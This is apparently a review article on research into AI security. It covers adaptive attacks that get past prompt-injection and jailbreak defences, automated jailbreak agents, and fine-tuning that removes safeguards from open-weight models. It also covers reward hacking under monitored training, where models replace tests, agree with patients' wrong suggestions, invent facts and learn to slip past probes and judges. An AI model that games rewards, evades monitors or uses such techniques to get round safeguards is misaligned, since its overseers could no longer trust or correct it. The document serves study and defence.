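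The training defences adjust the model's weights using examples of attacks, in the hope that the model will learn to resist attacks in general. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, StruQ and MetaSecAlign for prompt injections. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Most of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system's operator, and the models had evidently not learned from the examples to distrust these. Researchers had already found that training image models on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, and that only training that generates new attacks as it goes has helped much.

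A filter is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models that their developers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a Google product whose workings are not public. The search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence, and it produced attacks that read like ordinary office notes. A filter can catch those only if it also blocks many real office notes. The last column of the table suggests that some filters were already doing so, since PIGuard and Protect AI each roughly halved the number of users' tasks that the assistant completed. Blocking so much can't fully explain PIGuard's remaining protection, because Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. But nobody knows how much of that protection would remain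 if someone adjusted PIGuard to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat, along with the suspect material, and treats the material as safe if the model repeats the word. The attacker's text has to let this model repeat the word and still redirect the main model. Data Sentinel's developers had trained the checking model with adaptive attackers in mind, and had reported that it caught almost every attack, including those from GCG. Nasr and colleagues got past it with texts that redefined the task instead of openly replacing it. At first every attempt failed and the attacker's scores stayed flat. About midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked, and the scores then rose quickly. A tester with a smaller budget might well have stopped before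 the scores rose and reported that the defence held.

MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, that action probably came from the planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some of its texts happened to trigger the action only in the first run. With full knowledge of the method it succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret lowered the success rate by about 19 points.

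### Five hundred people

The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants submitted a text, watched the assistant reason and act, and tried again. They did not know which defences, if any, were in place. For each challenge, at least one participant succeeded.

The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search had one run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

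The results look different when success is counted per submission instead of per challenge. For one pair of tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. At least one attacker still succeeded, but an attacker who needed nine tries on average without MELON would need about 250 with it. PromptGuard showed no such benefit. On five of the six models in its challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. The filter probably didn't help attackers, though. The prizes rewarded short texts, so people who had found a working attack kept submitting trimmed versions, which raises the rate in any challenge where someone succeeds early.

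### Other retests

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for assistants that use external tools, six months before Nasr and colleagues released their results. Its attacks got past all eight and consistently succeeded more than half the time. This makes it less likely that Nasr and colleagues' result depends on their choice of defences or on their unusually elaborate attacks.

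Some defences perform poorly for reasons unrelated to attackers adapting. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026), a review, found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing material from the assistant's surroundings. This works when the benchmark's tasks don't need that material, but the defences fail in realistic jobs where the assistant has to reason about it.

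Nasr and colleagues excluded systems in which the assistant settles its plan before reading anything untrusted, because an attack on them would have been bound to fail in most of the selected tasks. They added that these systems suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful. The poor results of the twelve defences they tested therefore don't extend to designs that restrict what the assistant can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) tested rules enforced outside the model and described the result as consistent with such rules being harder for an adaptive attacker to get past than detection inside the model, though not as proof.

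The same pattern occurs in data privacy, where the attacker doesn't send a model any text. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it. Tokenizers commonly build their vocabulary from strings that occur often in their training text, so the vocabulary can reveal what that text contained. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses such traces to work out whether the training data included a particular dataset.

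*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains the leak with a simplified model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs at least a certain number of times. If the threshold is 1,000, a string that occurs 950 times elsewhere and 100 times in the dataset will be in the vocabulary only if the dataset was used. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere will be in the vocabulary either way, so the attacker learns nothing from finding it there. Most of the evidence therefore comes from strings that are rare in general but frequent in the dataset.

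Earlier researchers had proposed two defences but tested them only against fixed attacks. One randomises the order in which the tokenizer builds up its tokens. According to the threshold model, this order carries almost no evidence about a particular dataset, so randomising it removes very little. The other defence drops tokens with low counts. This weakens the evidence but can leave its own trace, because text that used the dropped tokens now breaks into smaller fragments. Jain and colleagues let the attacker know which defence was in use and recalibrate, for example by giving less weight to nearly unique tokens and more to moderately rare ones. At the vocabulary sizes real products use, none of the four defences they tested reduced the attacker to guessing, though a defence can fall short of that and still reduce the leak. Their attack also did less well when false positives were limited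 to 1%, losing some comparisons with an older method.

### Protection that partly survived

Coding agents such as Claude Code can load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. A malicious skill might lead an agent to leak a password while it does what the user asked. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillSonar, a guard that is itself a skill. It tells the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's request, then go ahead, change the plan or ask for confirmation. The researchers had a program write many versions of the guard, tried them against 95 malicious cases and kept the best.

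With a model called GLM-5, the SkillSonar guard reduced the success rate of attacks written before its final version existed. The rate fell from 48.2% to 10.4% for types of attack used to develop the guard, and from 60.6% to 11.5% for other types. In both cases, the guard stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Yang and colleagues then let their attack program rewrite its skills over three rounds, with feedback on why each attempt had failed. With the same budget, the program succeeded in 22.9% of cases against the guard and 45.1% against an unguarded agent, so the guard still stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

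The comparison is fair because the attacker had equal time with and without the guard. However, the guard's own developers ran the test, and they allowed three rounds, a small number next to 800 queries. They had also developed the guard using cases produced by the same attack program, so a different attacker might do better. Protection varied by type of attack. The success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks that steal or expose private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks that misrepresent what a skill is supposed to do. The agent can ignore the guard, and on one model, GPT-5.4, the agent also completed noticeably fewer of the users' tasks while under attack.

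PAD, a computer vision defence against adversarial patches, also partly withstood attacks redesigned to beat it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detector overlook the person carrying it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences on the same 94,000 images. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. Patches lowered the average score to 31. PAD raised it to 76, and another defence, SAC, raised it to 61. When the researchers designed new patches with full knowledge of each defence, PAD remained largely effective, but SAC was easy to bypass.

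Their explanation for PAD's success is a reason for caution. PAD uses a large, complex model to find the patch, which they say makes it hard to optimise a new patch by gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about a similar problem in 2018. If the attack failed because the gradient was hard to use, PAD's result may reflect the attack method as much as the defence, and a search that needs no gradient might succeed. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live cameras, and many other defences beat it on photographs of printed patches because it tends to mistake people for patches.

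Zheng and colleagues give a better reason why two lesser-known defences, Zmask and Jedi, survived. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector, and Jedi looks for areas of the image with unusually high information content. A patch seems to need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them weakens the patch. By contrast, LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can make a patch smoother without weakening it much. LGS was the easiest of the three to get round, even though it had scored highest on the old patches, with 72 against 59 for Jedi and 57 for Zmask.

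### Attackers that are programs

Adapting an attack used to require an expert to read the paper, find the weak assumption and write an attack that exploited it. AI systems can now do much of this. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, gave coding assistants the code of three defences against prompt injection. The assistants extracted the hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. The security of two of the defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depends partly on what the attacker doesn't know. *Claudini* (2026) applies automated research to the attack algorithms themselves and claims that the resulting algorithms are the best so far.

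Jailbreaking has become easier to automate too. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, try to persuade nine widely used models in conversation to give forbidden help. They conclude that jailbreaking is now inexpensive and open to non-experts. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, puts the reasoning models' overall success rate at 97.14%. Here too, it matters whether the rate counts conversations or forbidden requests. The nine targets had only their usual protections, so the study shows how easily persistent attacks can now be automated but does not test any particular new defence. The survey also describes attack models with about a billion parameters, small by current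 standards, that jailbreak much larger ones.

### Whether unlimited budgets prove too much

Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defence can be broken, and they let the attacker use unlimited computing power. One could object that every defence might fail under those conditions, in which case the test wouldn't separate good defences from bad ones. They reply that many security mechanisms do pass it.

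Their own data provide a more persuasive answer, because the attacks on AgentDojo did not need a huge number of queries. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. It is realistic to assume that an attacker would be willing to make a few hundred attempts. The test did separate the defences to some extent, as the results for PIGuard show.

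A more serious limitation is the access these attackers had. The search received the filters' confidence scores, and the competitors watched the assistant's reasoning. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually sees neither, and may get only one try. They could practise on their own account with the same product. That would bring them close to the test conditions if the defence works the same way there and the developer doesn't notice.

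Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to install and can still stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and they recommend them as one part of a larger defence. The static column of their results gives a rough idea of how well filters stop such attackers, since reusing a published template is about as unsophisticated as an attack can be. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped the template completely and Protect AI halved its success rate, but both made the system much worse for users. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly affected the template's success rate. The value of a filter also depends on how many attackers only reuse published attacks, and that number may fall now that a chatbot can adapt the attacks for them.

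## Models trained by reward that adjust to penalties and monitors

A training process can't intend to beat a penalty, as the attackers in those retests intended to beat a defence, but it still adapts to one. The steps of this adaptation are simple enough to work through by hand.

In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward, minus any penalty, is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below.

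Suppose code earns a reward of 3.5 if it passes the tests and 0.5 if it runs but fails them, and a monitor subtracts 3 when it flags tampering with the tests. In a group of sixteen answers, three solve the problem, eight fail, and five pass by tampering. The monitor flags four of those five. The three solutions and the missed tampering then earn 3.5 each, the other twelve answers earn 0.5 each, and the average is 1.25. The missed tampering and the real solutions are each 2.25 above the average, so the update strengthens them equally. It also strengthens whatever set the missed tampering apart from the four answers the monitor caught. In later rounds, the unchanged monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of the tampering.

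### When the reward itself is a guess

The same thing can happen without a monitor if the reward imperfectly measures what the developers want. Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Over-optimisation begins when raising that score further makes the answers worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the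 gold one. The small reward model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

They described the gold score R as a function of d, the distance between the optimised policy and the starting one. This distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula depends on the optimisation method. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest learned score is kept.

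- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and a larger β means that errors in the learned score cancel the gains sooner. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, which for best-of-n is at d = α/2β. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

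Random error in the learned score would not produce this fall. Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. On average, half of any improvement in the learned score is then real and half is luck, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never drops. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise in their experiment must behave differently or that something else was also involved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes noise from bias, such as a judge scoring long or flattering answers too highly. It attributes reward hacking to training that increasingly optimizes for what the bias rewards.

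Later researchers found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training measure kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

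A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that its accuracy among the best answers is what matters, because training moves the policy towards them. Average accuracy is a static test on ordinary answers, which the policy soon stops producing.

### Staying close to the start

If the damage comes from the policy moving too far from its starting point, developers can limit the distance, commonly with a KL penalty that subtracts more reward the further the policy moves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalised policy scored no better than an unpenalised one. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

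Developers then need to know where to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The policy could safely move further when K is well below log M, but it risks exploiting errors in the reward model when K is well above it. The rule closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the permitted divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

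Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more cautious early training made a model less safe when it was trained further. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of human preferences, at three levels of caution about departing from its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against three learned reward models and tracked its accuracy on school maths problems. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which the learned reward ran ahead of accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

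This is weak evidence. Three results can come in six orders, so damage would rise with caution one time in six even if caution made no difference. But the paper reports p < 0.05 and mentions no repeat runs. The setting that made the first stage more cautious also strengthened the drift penalty in the second stage, so either stage could have caused the difference. By the paper's definition, the learned reward also lagged behind accuracy for most of the training, and the damage measure ignores those periods.

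The results also don't fit the explanation Sahoo and colleagues propose, which is that cautious training makes a model's answers less varied and so pushes them away from the reward models' training data. Variety was almost identical at all three levels of caution, and the most cautious version's answers were the closest to that training data. The appendix proves that variety does not fall as caution rises, which contradicts the proposition the proof is meant to support. The study gives reason to test whether cautious early training helps later on, but little reason to avoid it.

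### Training against a monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a more thorough experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three training environments in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to exploit the reward without being prompted to.

| Environment | Intended task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can replace the tests with its own |
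| Medical chat | Give the diagnosis a physician gave | 1.0 for matching the physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion | Agree with the patient |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph about a famous person | Marks for detail, correctness and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

The team ran each setting ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. In the coding environment, a run counted as reward hacking if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training. The second criterion catches models that escaped the monitor by no longer attempting the problems, as some did. In the other two environments, the team measured how often the trained model exploited the reward on test questions.

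The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge is a larger language model that reads its answers. In the basic version, a flagged answer lost 3.0 in reward, the same amount that passing the tests earned. Most coding runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

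A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. On a fixed set of coding answers, GLM 5.1 was right 85% of the time and Qwen3 235B 86%. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable monitors generally lost less accuracy during training.

To find out why, the team simulated monitors that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones, even where the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors because they have no pattern, but the real monitors' errors did have patterns, and the models learned to exploit them. The same distinction between noise and bias applies to reward models.

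With the 90% monitor, honest work also had a higher average reward than hacking. A successful hack receives 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times in ten, so its average reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. When hacking typically began, the model was solving about 35% of the problems it tried, so the average reward for an honest attempt was 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 before penalties. The monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, which reduces that average by 0.3 to 1.25.

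This result depends on s, the share of attempted problems the model solves. With a monitor that catches nine hacks in ten, an honest attempt is worth 3s + 0.2, which equals the value of a hack (0.8) when s is 20%. Qwen3-4B could solve about that share of these problems before training. On problems it cannot solve at all, an honest attempt is worth only 0.2, so hacking earns more reward on average. With a 70% accurate monitor and a solve rate of 35%, a hack is worth 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. Average reward alone therefore doesn't explain why the 70% monitor did at least as well as the real ones. Its errors stayed random throughout, while the real monitors became less accurate as the models adapted.

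### How strongly to apply it

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can get past a probe. It can give kinds of answer that the probe already misjudged before training, or its internal activity can shift so that the probe no longer detects what it once would have. In the runs with a probe penalty, the first came early and the second only after hacking had become common. In the runs monitored by a judge, hacks came to include more text that explained or justified the code. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of these hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, although each such feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes. Models trained against one judge also got past others. The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Adding a second judge afterwards as an independent check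 may therefore be less useful than it sounds.

The team varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor flagged an answer, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. Models hacked less when the penalty made up more of the total reward (a correlation of −0.65). Their internal activity also tended to shift more away from the probe, but this relationship was much weaker (0.24). Weak penalties produced no trade-off, because the models hacked despite the penalty. With a penalty worth up to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated. When the monitor penalizes most answers, an empty answer that it doesn't flag can score above average.

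Screening drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. It stopped the models' internal activity from shifting away from the probe, but the models still exploited errors the probe had from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges. Even screening with perfect knowledge of which answers were hacks failed in four runs out of ten. It removed only answers that replaced the tests and had no correct solution. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward, so training continued to strengthen the habit of replacing tests.

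A model can also change in ways that don't show up in its rate of hacking. In one run with a probe that flagged many answers, the model never started hacking. But after training, the probe caught only 48% of a fixed set of hacks, down from 89%. If a new loophole had appeared later, the probe would have been a much worse safeguard than one would expect from the lack of hacking during training.

### What reduced hacking

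Training on easier problems made hacking less common, even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs on the standard coding problems ended in hacking, but only six of ten did when the team used problems the model could already solve about half of. If difficulty made no difference, all four clean runs would fall in the easier group about 4% of the time, so these twenty runs alone don't rule out chance. But monitored runs showed the same pattern, and on the easier problems hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The results hardly changed when the team doubled the training on the easier problems from 400 to 800 steps.

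Average reward cannot explain this, because an unmonitored hack always earns 3.5 and honest work never earns more. The comparison within each group probably matters more. Wong and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. If a group contains one hack and fifteen failures, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of those fifteen other answers are honest solutions instead, it is only 0.9 above, so training reinforces the hack much less.

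The team then tried these lessons in the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more answers, used easier training data, and either replaced the judge with a more capable one or used the probe for screening. In medical chat, both monitors reduced agreement with wrong suggestions to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance compared with the unmonitored model. In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated the hacking, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9%. Not every lesson carried over to this task, since the easier data and the screening slightly hurt the probe's results.

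These results all come from one small model, trained without written-out reasoning in environments whose loopholes the researchers knew in advance. A larger model might find subtler hacks, and in ordinary training nobody has correct labels to check the monitor against.

### Penalising a loophole or removing it

Each environment also had a version without the loophole, so one can compare adding a penalty with fixing the loophole. In the biography task, the fix was to count detail once instead of twice. The table shows average scores out of 1 on test biographies. Correctness is the share of stated facts that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia.

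| Training | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Loophole removed | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Loophole present, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Loophole present, basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Loophole present, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Loophole present, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The improved judge stopped the model from padding its biographies with invented details, but accuracy rose only about a third as much as with the repaired reward. A penalty leaves the incentive to exploit a loophole in place, and it also reduces the model's reward for honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. Once a loophole is gone, further training can't rediscover it, and the model gains nothing by changing its internal activity to hide it.

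The hard part of fixing a reward is finding the loophole. Wong and colleagues could remove theirs because they had put them there, but the repaired biography reward still needed another fix. Models trained on an earlier version had learned to write extremely simple statements, so the team added a penalty for text at too low a reading level.

Rubrics can contain similar defects, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing them before training starts, to complement measures applied during training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy's target keeps changing. Other methods change how heavily training relies on the score. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) raised an independent judge's score from 0.27 to 0.32 but narrowed the gap between that judge and the training measure by only 21%.

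### Whether patching can keep pace

There is a more general argument that repairs and monitors must eventually fail if optimisation continues without limit. No practical reward captures everything its designers care about, so the highest-scoring behaviour will often be one they did not intend. Each patch lowers the score of only those unintended behaviours that somebody has noticed. Developers are also training models on longer and more open-ended tasks, which allow more kinds of behaviour, and using more computing power to search among them. A policy gets a score for every attempt the budget allows, while a monitor can learn what people want only from a limited supply of human judgements. Today's training may be far from the limit of unlimited optimisation, and better design could still prevent a lot of hacking before then.

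Aouad and colleagues' result supports the point about information, because the achievable gain grows slowly with the number of human comparisons. The claim that stronger optimisers must do more damage has less support. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for both, and the larger policy exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one. They tested few sizes, all small by today's standards. The results for the more capable judges suggest that monitors can also improve as models do.

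*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) offers a method that doesn't need a list of loopholes. The agent first learns from examples of honest behaviour to estimate how good a course of action is. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates two futures, one in which it trains on the experience and one in which it doesn't. It scores both with its current estimate and discards the experience if training on it would lead to a lower score. In one test, an agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives a large reward for behaviour that moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to press the tile, while an agent using the method predicts that learning from the tile's reward would make it worse at moving the box, and discards the experience.

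The method worked over ten seeds in each of four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. If the agent's estimates are never off by more than ε, it is also guaranteed not to accept an experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

The method therefore depends on accurate estimates, which in turn depend on the honest examples. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the fault. In the grid worlds, random exploration soon finds the loophole, so Opryshko and colleagues collected the examples in versions without it. In one of those worlds, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the method worked only when they also gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

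## Safeguards in models whose weights the attacker can retrain

The last section covered training run by the developer, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep training the model for their own purposes. Many companies and research groups release such open-weight models so that outsiders can study them, adapt them and run them privately.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. It uses the same kind of small updates as the original training but needs far fewer of them. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes so that it summarises them better. An attacker can fine-tune the same model on harmful material so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

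Filters and monitors don't help, because an attacker who runs a private copy of the model can leave them out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that rules about who may use the model don't work either, since everyone has access to the weights. The only protection left is in the weights, which the attacker can change. The attacker chooses how long to train and with which settings, and can start again from a fresh copy if an attempt fails or ruins the model. The developer sees none of this. The developer also can't recall the copies already in circulation, which is one reason many governments are concerned about open models, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

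A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove by retraining the model. Researchers usually measure this resistance by the number of training steps needed to remove the safeguard, where each step is a single update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples.

### Two defences that failed a retest

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR, a defence that repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for a limited number of steps during safety training, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves little. They described TAR as the first method that was robust under the stress tests they considered. Another defence, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful answers towards random noise, so that less information remains for an attacker to use in retraining.

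Qi, Wei and colleagues retested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the retest showed that small changes to the attack, such as different training software, data or random seeds, overturned the original conclusions. The seed is the most telling change because it takes no insight into the defence, and if a new seed alone can change the result, the original result was partly luck.

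### Fifteen defences and a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker changes only how long they train. They first surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and still capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. Twelve of the fifteen use what the researchers call anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use what they call self-destruction, which is meant to make the model lose its general abilities if it does learn that behaviour.

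The survey also sorts the defences into four types by what they train the model to do. The table gives examples of each.

| Aim of the defence's training | Attacker it is designed for | Examples | Tested over a longer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that survive small changes to the weights or internal activity | One who moves the model only a short distance | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | All three |
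| Internal activity that carries little harmful information | One who relies on what is in the model at release | RepNoise | No |
| A chosen outcome after a simulated attack | One who trains for about as long as the simulation | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Booster and CTRAP |
| A link between learning harm and losing ability | One who cannot learn the first without the second | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, after such a step, it would answer even ordinary conversation with an error message. This is meant to leave an attacker with a useless model.

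According to Zloczower and colleagues, all fifteen safeguards have the same weakness. The developer designs the protection for a limited attacker, and nothing maintains it once someone else is changing the weights. Small updates in any direction may make the released model hardly more harmful, but an attacker who keeps training it may still get past the protection.

They tested six of the defences on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps), and they repeated it at three settings. This gave 72 runs on defended models, plus 12 on undefended ones for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they tested the model's general ability with 600 quiz questions and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how useful its answers to harmful requests were.

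In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The count alone overstates how badly the defences failed, because it includes a run in which harmfulness rose by only 0.022. Comparison with undefended models better measures durable gain, the reduction in harmfulness that remains after an attack. On Llama-3.1, under the attack with the largest updates, the undefended model finished with a harmfulness of 0.528 and the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527. The durable gain in that case was therefore at most 0.013.

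Results elsewhere were more mixed. On a model called Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but it lowered quiz accuracy from 66% to 43% even before any attack. On another model, Qwen3, an attack on VAA raised harmfulness to 0.24 but left the attacker with a much less capable model. Its quiz accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, roughly what guessing achieves on four-option questions. CTRAP was meant to make attacked models lose capability in this way, but it mostly failed to do so on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while accuracy fell only from 57% to 50%.

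Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of these defences delay an attack without preventing it. Even the delay seems modest, since in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the undefended model. The results fit the plateau explanation, but other explanations remain possible because the team didn't measure whether the models had left the region that each defence protects. They also ran each attack only once per setting and tested none of the defences that remove harmful information. However, they used the same attack against every defence, and an attacker who tailored it might do better.

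### Searching over attacks

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, let the attacker choose the settings as well. For each pairing of 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering, they ran an automated 40-trial search for the settings that made the model most harmful. An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, some models looked very harmful because they complied with everything, even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful.

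For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74, on the same kind of scale that Zloczower and colleagues used. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3 with added defences, including TAR and Circuit Breakers. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' developers had released, so the defences did not fail because of faulty reconstruction. The most damaging attacks usually combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Taking the best of several hundred trials inflates the score a little, but an attacker can also run many trials and keep the best model.

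Outcomes varied with the attack, so the benchmark also reports each model's average over all the malicious attacks. A model with a high maximum and a low average can be broken, but an attacker may have to search for a while to find an attack that works. The results showed no simple pattern in which models are harder to tamper with. Additional training after the first, general phase seemed to have opposite effects on resistance in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 models.

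Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared developers' claims with outside tests. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous material out

All these defences are meant to suppress or remove harmful material that a model has already learned. A common explanation for their weakness is that the knowledge remains in the model, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Developers can instead remove the material from the original training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch.

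O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They compiled a list of terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged documents containing at least two of them. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter, used for part of the data, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

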